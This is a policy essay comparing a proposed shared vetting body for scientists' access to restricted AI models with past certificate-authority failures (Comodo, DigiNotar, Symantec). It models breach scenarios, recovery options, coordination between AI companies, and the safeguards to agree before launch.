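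Interviewing scientists might not help either, because they could honestly describe their work as peaceful without knowing that it was for a weapon. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

Even a good judge of character would make many mistakes, because malicious applicants are presumably rare. Suppose 10,000 scientists apply and ten of them mean harm. A reviewer who recognises 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly suspects 5% of the honest ones will stop nine of the ten, but will also turn away about 500 honest scientists. Fewer than 2% of the people rejected will be malicious, and one malicious applicant will still get in. These percentages are invented, and a real reviewer might do much worse.

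Weber wants to limit such models to trusted researchers and deny them to researchers from Russia, China and North Korea. A rule about nationality or employer is much easier to apply than a judgement about intent, but it would shut out many harmless scientists. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

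The comparison is much closer if the body does not have to judge intent. A CA does not promise that a website's owner is honest, and a swindler can get a valid certificate for a site he controls. The body could likewise confirm only a scientist's identity, job and laboratory oversight, and leave the AI companies to watch for misuse. This is the most sensible division of work, but several of the scientists in Anthropic's cases might well have passed such checks, leaving aside the rules about countries. The influenza researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context, and the orthopoxvirus application described access to high-containment laboratories.

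*BioTIER* (2026), a set of test questions for measuring which biology requests a model refuses, lists the difficulty of checking intent, "not just identity", among the obstacles to varying access by user, and also mentions shared and faked credentials. It recommends opening one category of sensitive material to verified scientists under institutional oversight and refusing another to almost everyone, whatever their credentials. Refusing the second category is a useful safeguard because it still works when vetting fails.

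### Who would look for an invented scientist?

A false certificate for google.com harms Google, which knows which certificates it ordered and has every reason to search the logs for others. A real professor might likewise object to a false credential issued in their name, but if the professor is invented, there is nobody to object.

Academic publishing shows how easily a fake identity can pass an automatic check. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (2025) uncovered 94 reviewer profiles involving fake identities. Dishonest researchers borrowed other people's names and records, then used the profiles to write favourable reviews of their own papers. OpenReview, a platform that runs peer review for conferences, had emailed a link to each profile's address, and someone had clicked it. The check worked as designed, but it proved only that the person controlled the address. A CA makes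 a similar check before it issues a basic certificate, but this isn't enough to vet a scientist.

Banks have more experience with invented identities. The Federal Reserve's *Payments Fraud Insights* (2019) explains that ordinary identity theft is typically discovered sooner than fraud with an invented identity, because the victim notices strange charges. The Boston Fed's *A victimless crime?* (2022) estimates that invented identities caused $20 billion of losses in 2020. The victims are often children whose Social Security numbers the fraudsters used, and they may not learn of the fraud until years later, when they discover that their credit is ruined.

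A university could fill part of this gap. It knows whom it employs, so it could compare its staff list with the credentials issued in its name and report any it did not recognise. The comparison with websites then works quite well, provided somebody at the university does the checking. It fails if the institution is a front, because a front would confirm every name on its list. Feldman and colleagues accept that a government with enough money could set up such an institution, and they expect vetting mainly to deter people acting alone.

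### Knowledge that nobody can revoke

Revoking a false certificate stops the attack wherever browsers learn of the revocation. It could not recover any mail already intercepted in Iran, but users there could change their passwords. Revoking a scientist's access to an AI model would not remove what they had already learnt from it about making a virus more dangerous.

In Anthropic's other cases, bans achieved little once the work was under way. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the group, but by then the group had built simulation tools that ran offline without Claude. The operator of the platform behind the chikungunya application returned within days of a ban in May 2026, and the research continued. None of these users had passed any vetting, so a shared body might have kept them out at the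 start, but it could not have taken away their software or research afterwards.

The models' speed makes this worse. One user drafted the whole orthopoxvirus grant application with Claude in about an hour, including the experimental design and the statistics. Even if the shared body had to revoke access within 24 hours, as CAs must revoke certificates in the most serious cases, the user would have finished long before the deadline.

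But producing a virus takes more than a grant application. Laboratory work takes months and runs into problems, and the influenza researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Cutting off such a user early could still deny them most of the help they wanted. Revocation is therefore useful against long projects, but it offers little protection when a single answer gives the user the missing information. The check before approval matters most in that case, and it is the part of the work for which CAs offer the least guidance.

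## What do the cases predict for a shared vetting body?

A shared vetting body's first serious failure will probably begin at one of the universities that confirm its scientists, and the body's first account of that failure will probably be too reassuring. How much harm the failure does will depend largely on what the body and the AI companies agree on before launch.

Suppose the body has issued credentials to 20,000 scientists, and five AI companies accept them. Offices at 400 universities confirm who works there, about 50 scientists each. A credential lasts a year, and the issue dates are spread evenly. About 2,000 of the scientists have clearance for the most restricted models. The body has 40 reviewers who each spend 30 hours a week on checks, and a full check takes two hours. If the body had to check everyone again, it would need

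20,000 × 2 ÷ (40 × 30) ≈ 33 weeks

All these numbers are invented, and the result is optimistic because it assumes that the reviewers take no new applicants in the meantime and that every scientist replies promptly. The body would need about 333 reviewers to finish in four weeks.

### Someone takes over a university office's account

An attacker could take over one office's account and confirm six scientists who do not exist. Comodo suffered a similar attack, and its internal check caught the false certificate orders within hours. A shared vetting body would probably take longer to notice, because an invented virologist is much less conspicuous than an unexpected certificate order for Google.

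The university is best placed to notice the false scientists. If the body's software notifies a second person at the university of every new confirmation, that person could object within a day or two. If the university compares its staff list with the body's records only once a month, the false scientists could have access for several weeks. If nobody compares the lists, they could keep their access until their credentials expire, unless an AI company notices requests that don't fit the stated research.

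The body could cancel the six credentials and suspend the account, but it would then have to find out whether there were others. If every credential records which office confirmed the scientist, the reviewers can recheck all 50 from that university in 100 hours of work, less than half a day for the whole team. Otherwise the body may have to recheck all 20,000.

A limit on how many people an office can confirm would have reduced the damage further. An office with 50 scientists on one-year credentials confirms about one person a week, so the software could hold back any confirmations beyond three in a week until a reviewer has phoned the university. The body could also activate each new credential only after two days, which would rarely inconvenience a scientist joining a laboratory and would give the second person time to object.

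The attacker might also try another university. Comodo believed the same person broke into a second reseller 11 days later, and it credited its new controls with preventing more false certificates. The body should therefore tighten the controls on all 400 offices immediately, before it has finished investigating the first break-in.

### An intruder reaches the central records

DigiNotar is the closest precedent for a case in which an intruder has spent weeks inside the vetting body's systems, able to sign credentials and alter the signing records.

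A shared vetting body might well be the first to notice a breach, but it would probably miss part of the damage. DigiNotar's own test missed the Google certificate used in Iran, which went undetected for 49 days. DigiNotar consulted an outside security firm on 25 July, and the firm reported two days later. According to Hoogstraaten and colleagues, it identified only one of the eight compromised CA servers.

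DigiNotar also kept its servers running after it detected the break-in. The servers signed another 124 false certificates the next day, and investigators found traces of the intruder up to 24 July, five days after detection. A vetting body should stop signing credentials as soon as it suspects a breach. At first, this would interrupt few scientists' work, because only about 385 of the 20,000 credentials expire in a given week.

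The AI companies could help detect forged credentials by sending the body a daily list of the credentials users have presented. A credential missing from the body's records would be a strong sign of forgery. But an intruder who can alter the records can add a matching entry, so the companies also need older copies of the records for comparison.

Once the body confirms the breach, the companies can refuse every credential signed with its key. They then have to decide what to do about the 20,000 people who hold those credentials, nearly all of whom are honest.

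### Cutting off 20,000 scientists

An immediate cut-off would block every honest scientist as well as every impostor who relied on a false credential. With the reviewers clearing 600 people a week, the average wait for clearance would be about 17 weeks.

Scientists who lost their vetted access would not lose AI altogether. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* (2026), for example, they could still use the company's Opus models. For many projects, this would be only an inconvenience.

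Some work can't wait, however, such as the pandemic preparedness projects that OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* (2026) is meant to support. If the breach happened during an outbreak, the people on those projects would have to go first in the queue. The Dutch government made a similar distinction in 2011. CIO reported that the minister responsible, Donner, wanted websites to replace their DigiNotar certificates by that Saturday but allowed more time for automatic traffic between computers.

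The companies could instead cut off only the credentials issued since the intruder arrived. This could not have helped DigiNotar's customers, because a forged certificate might have carried an old date and a genuine serial number. It would work for a vetting body if the companies held dated copies of its records from before the break-in. Each copy should contain a fingerprint of every complete credential, since a forger could reuse a serial number. The companies would then keep accepting only credentials whose fingerprints appear in those copies.

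This would greatly shorten the recovery. DigiNotar's intruder had been in the network for 32 days when the company noticed. In 32 days, the vetting body would issue about 1,750 credentials, which its reviewers could recheck in three weeks. At first nobody would know when the intruder had arrived, so the companies might suspend all of the roughly 4,900 credentials issued in the previous 90 days. They could restore many of these once investigators established that date.

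The third choice is for each company to go back to vetting its own users. Companies have one advantage, which is that they can see whether a user's past requests fit the research they described. But if the average scientist uses two companies' models, the companies would have to make 40,000 checks, which would take a combined 80 reviewers 33 weeks. A company that had relied on the shared body for years might have no reviewers of its own.

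| Choice after a central breach | Scientists who lose access | Time to recheck them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off everyone at once | 20,000 | 33 weeks | Nearly all of them are honest |
| Cut off by date of issue, using outside copies | About 4,900, then about 1,750 once the date of the break-in is known | Three to eight weeks | Useless without copies, or if the intruder arrived earlier than investigators think |
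| Return to each company's own checks | Everyone, until each company has checked them | 33 weeks with 80 reviewers | Needs staff the companies may no longer have |

Cutting off access by date is clearly the best choice if the copies exist. If they don't, the companies should cut off everyone's access to restricted models and recheck the 2,000 scientists with the highest clearance first, which would take a little over three weeks. Letting scientists keep access until they were rechecked would leave an impostor with access for 17 weeks on average, and perhaps for all 33.

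### Years of careless checks come to light

In the last case, no attack is known, but an AI company rechecks a few scientists and finds that their universities never looked at the laboratory safety records they claimed to have approved. The vetting body had not checked either, and this has gone on for years.

Outsiders took about six years to notice Symantec's improper test certificates, and they eventually had public logs to search. A vetting body could not publish as much about the scientists it vets, so a similar failure could easily go unnoticed for as long.

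People inside a vetting body may know about its failures long before outsiders do. Google wrote in September 2017 that Symantec had been aware of security deficiencies at its partners "for some time". In one example from Mozilla's list of Symantec's failures, three of the four partners had issued Extended Validation certificates without the required audits. Symantec discovered this and repeated the checks, but it apparently did not change the software to prevent a repeat, and it did not report the certificates to Mozilla as mis-issued.

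Larger audit samples could expose carelessness sooner. Symantec's 2017 review found errors in about 2.4% of CrossCert's certificates. CrossCert's auditor had looked at 25 certificates. At that error rate, a random sample of 25 would contain no errors about 55% of the time, and a sample of 150 would contain none about 3% of the time. A vetting body would need 300 hours for 150 checks, at two hours each.

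But a random sample of 150 from all 20,000 scientists would probably miss any given university, so a single careless office could go unnoticed. Someone independent of the body should therefore recheck at least two scientists from each of the 400 offices every year. That would take 1,600 hours, a little over a week's work for the body's whole staff.

Once the body learns that universities have vetted scientists carelessly, it can cancel any credential it finds unjustified. But it can't rely on the universities' own files to identify those credentials, because the files may be as unreliable as those of Symantec's partners. Reviewers would have to ask for new evidence, and some of them should come from outside the body, since its supervision had failed.

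An immediate cut-off is hard to justify, because 20,000 people would lose access for an average of 17 weeks when nobody has identified an impostor. Some of them might borrow a colleague's account, which would make monitoring harder. But one wrong approval among the 2,000 scientists with the highest clearance could do serious harm, so the companies could suspend that group and vet them again themselves. At two companies per scientist, that would take 4,000 checks, or a little over three weeks' work for 80 reviewers.

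For the other 18,000 scientists, a staged cut-off works well. The companies would first refuse any new credential based on the old checks, much as Chrome 65 did with Symantec. Reviewers would then recheck the scientists in groups of about 2,500, starting with those whose checks are oldest. Each group would take a little over four weeks, and scientists would lose access only if they failed the new check or missed the deadline.

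The groups should be based on the date of the last full check, because a credential renewed last month may depend on a careless check from four years ago. Google faced the same problem when DigiCert took over from Symantec. Certificates that relied on Symantec's old checks could last no more than 13 months.

Under this plan, an impostor in the last group would keep access for about seven months, which is a real risk. By comparison, Chrome's users waited 19 months after Google's first proposal for the version that rejected all certificates from Symantec's old systems.

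### Who would decide?

AI companies have no equivalent of the browser makers' root programmes, which have published rules for issuers and staff who decide when to stop trusting one. Without one, each of the five companies would have to decide for itself during the emergency whether to stop trusting the vetting body, probably with little idea of what the other four would do.

Each of the five companies would have a reason to wait before rejecting the body's approvals. Google noted in its first proposal about Symantec that when only one browser rejects a CA, people often blame the browser. A virologist who lost access to one company's model while a competitor's still worked might well blame the company and move her laboratory's subscription. But if an attacker needs only one capable model, the danger lasts until the last company stops accepting those approvals.

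Browser makers coordinated over Symantec mostly by talking in public. Google could not predict what Microsoft and Apple would do, because neither announced such decisions in advance, but it could discuss the matter with Mozilla. Fisher, who presented Chrome's final plan, wrote that the team had considered the latest responses from Mozilla and Symantec. The discussion had taken four months, which might be acceptable when the problem is careless checks but is far too slow when it is a breach.

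One solution is to agree in advance that if any two companies call for a suspension, all five will suspend the body's credentials for seven days. Requiring two would prevent a single company from disrupting its competitors' business. Any company could still choose by itself to stop accepting the credentials. After the seven days, each company would decide whether to accept them again and publish its reasons. Lawyers would need to review the agreement first, because competitors that jointly refuse a supplier may violate competition law.

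Governments would also want to influence decisions about access. Microsoft delayed its DigiNotar update in the Netherlands "at the explicit request of the Dutch government" (Forstrom, 2011), though Dutch customers could still install it by hand. A government whose own researchers had lost access to a model might ask an AI company for a similar exemption. The US government would be in a strong position to ask, since it is already Anthropic's partner in vetting life scientists. The companies should therefore agree beforehand on who can request an exemption. Exempting named people who have been rechecked would be safer than exempting a whole country.

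Suspended scientists also need to know how the body will decide whose access to restore first. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter recommends "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied criteria" for deciding who is a legitimate user. The criteria for restoring access should meet the same standard. Otherwise, scientists at famous universities will probably regain access first because their institutions know whom to contact.

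### How likely is each kind of trouble?

The percentages here are judgements based on a small number of cases, so they are only rough.

| Prediction | Confidence | Cases that support it | Cases that fit less well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first serious failure will come through a university office or another delegate | Fairly high, about 75% | Comodo's Italian partner; Symantec's four partners | DigiNotar's intruder came in through its own web servers |
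| An outsider will discover the failure, or the worst part of it | Moderate, about 65% | DigiNotar, Symantec, Fina and eMudhra | Comodo caught the false orders itself |
| The body's first account will understate the damage | High, about 85% | DigiNotar, Symantec, and Microsoft's stolen key | Comodo's count of nine certificates was right |
| AI companies will go on accepting the credentials after they have lost confidence in the body | High, about 85% | Comodo and Symantec | Browser makers dropped DigiNotar within days |

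Attackers are most likely to get in through a delegate, partly because there are so many delegates. If each of the 400 offices had an independent 0.5% chance of losing control of its account in a given year, the chance of at least one such loss would be about 87%. The central system would have to be very badly protected to have that high a chance of being breached. A breach there would do much more damage, though, so the body can't neglect it.

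The well-known cases probably overstate how often outsiders find a failure, because a CA that catches a mistake early and repairs it quietly may never attract attention. A vetting body's records would also be less public than the certificate logs. The outsiders who notice a failure would most likely be AI companies and universities, and then only if somebody there had the job of looking.

First accounts of a failure tend to be wrong, even when nobody is lying, because the organisation has to say something before it has finished investigating. Symantec published a "Final Report" on its test certificates and then, according to Mozilla, had to update it many times. The totals usually grow, though Comodo's count of further compromised resellers went down. AI companies should generally treat the vetting body's first count after a failure as a minimum.

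The safest of these predictions is that AI companies will be reluctant to drop a large issuer. Browser makers were reluctant even though Comodo's and Symantec's customers could go to other CAs, and scientists vetted by a shared body might have no alternative. One reader who commented on Mozilla's account of the Comodo case argued that a browser maker unwilling to withdraw trust should be far more careful about granting it. That is good advice for AI companies too, but care at the start is not enough, because Symantec had bought some of the oldest and most widely accepted CA brands. The companies also need to make it easier to leave the shared body.

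### Terms to settle before launch

An AI company has the most bargaining power before it accepts its first credential. Five terms would matter most.

The body should keep records where an intruder in its systems cannot change them. Hoogstraaten and colleagues recommend separating logs from the systems they describe, if necessary with a device that lets data flow in only one direction. Every day, the body would send each AI company a fingerprint of every new credential, with the date, the office that confirmed the scientist and the date of the last full check. Berke and colleagues want policymakers to work out who will run the records of biological designs they propose before anyone spends more on the technology. Here, the five companies are obvious candidates to hold the copies, because they rely on the records.

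The body's software needs to limit what each university office can approve. An office should be able to confirm only its own staff and only a few new people a week, and the highest clearance should also require a central review. Symantec's partners were not supposed to issue Extended Validation certificates, but the software let them. Mozilla judges an issuer by "capability, not intent", and the same principle makes sense here. If an office's account could approve a stranger for the most restricted model, the body should assume that it eventually will. Visiting scholars and independent researchers should go to a central reviewer, because an office can't check them against its staff list.

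The agreement should also set a deadline for disclosure. Comodo notified Mozilla about 26 hours after the attacker ordered the certificates, so a deadline of 24 hours from the first suspicion is demanding but realistic. The body should tell all five companies at the same time, because an attacker could exploit any company that hears later. A fuller written report could follow within 72 hours. The report should give both the number of credentials known to be false and the number that the body can't rule out. Symantec and Google argued partly because one was counting known cases and the other was counting possible ones.

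Shorter-lived credentials would limit the damage from unnoticed failures, but the body's staff can't repeat the full check very often. With 40 reviewers and a two-hour check at every renewal, credentials would have to last at least 33 weeks, even if the body took no new applicants. Separating the credential from the check would solve this. A credential could last 30 days, with the university confirming each month that the scientist still works there, while the full check remains valid for a year. At a minute each, confirming 50 people would take a university office less than an hour a month.

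If the body stops signing credentials after a breach, all 20,000 scientists will lose access within a month because each credential lasts only 30 days, even though no company decided to cut them off. The companies should therefore be able to use their own copies of the records to extend credentials for people the body approved before the breach.

The last term is an exit plan that everyone has practised. Another reader of Mozilla's post on Comodo suggested that browser makers stage fake attacks, like a fire drill, to test how CAs respond. Once a year, the vetting body could pretend to have lost its records. The companies would have to work out from their own copies which credentials to keep, and a second organisation would spend 400 hours rechecking 200 scientists. That organisation would need access to the applicants' documents, so scientists should agree to the transfer when they apply.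 DigiCert was already a CA and still took about four months from the final plan to take over Symantec's checking and issuing, so an organisation that had never vetted a scientist would need much longer.
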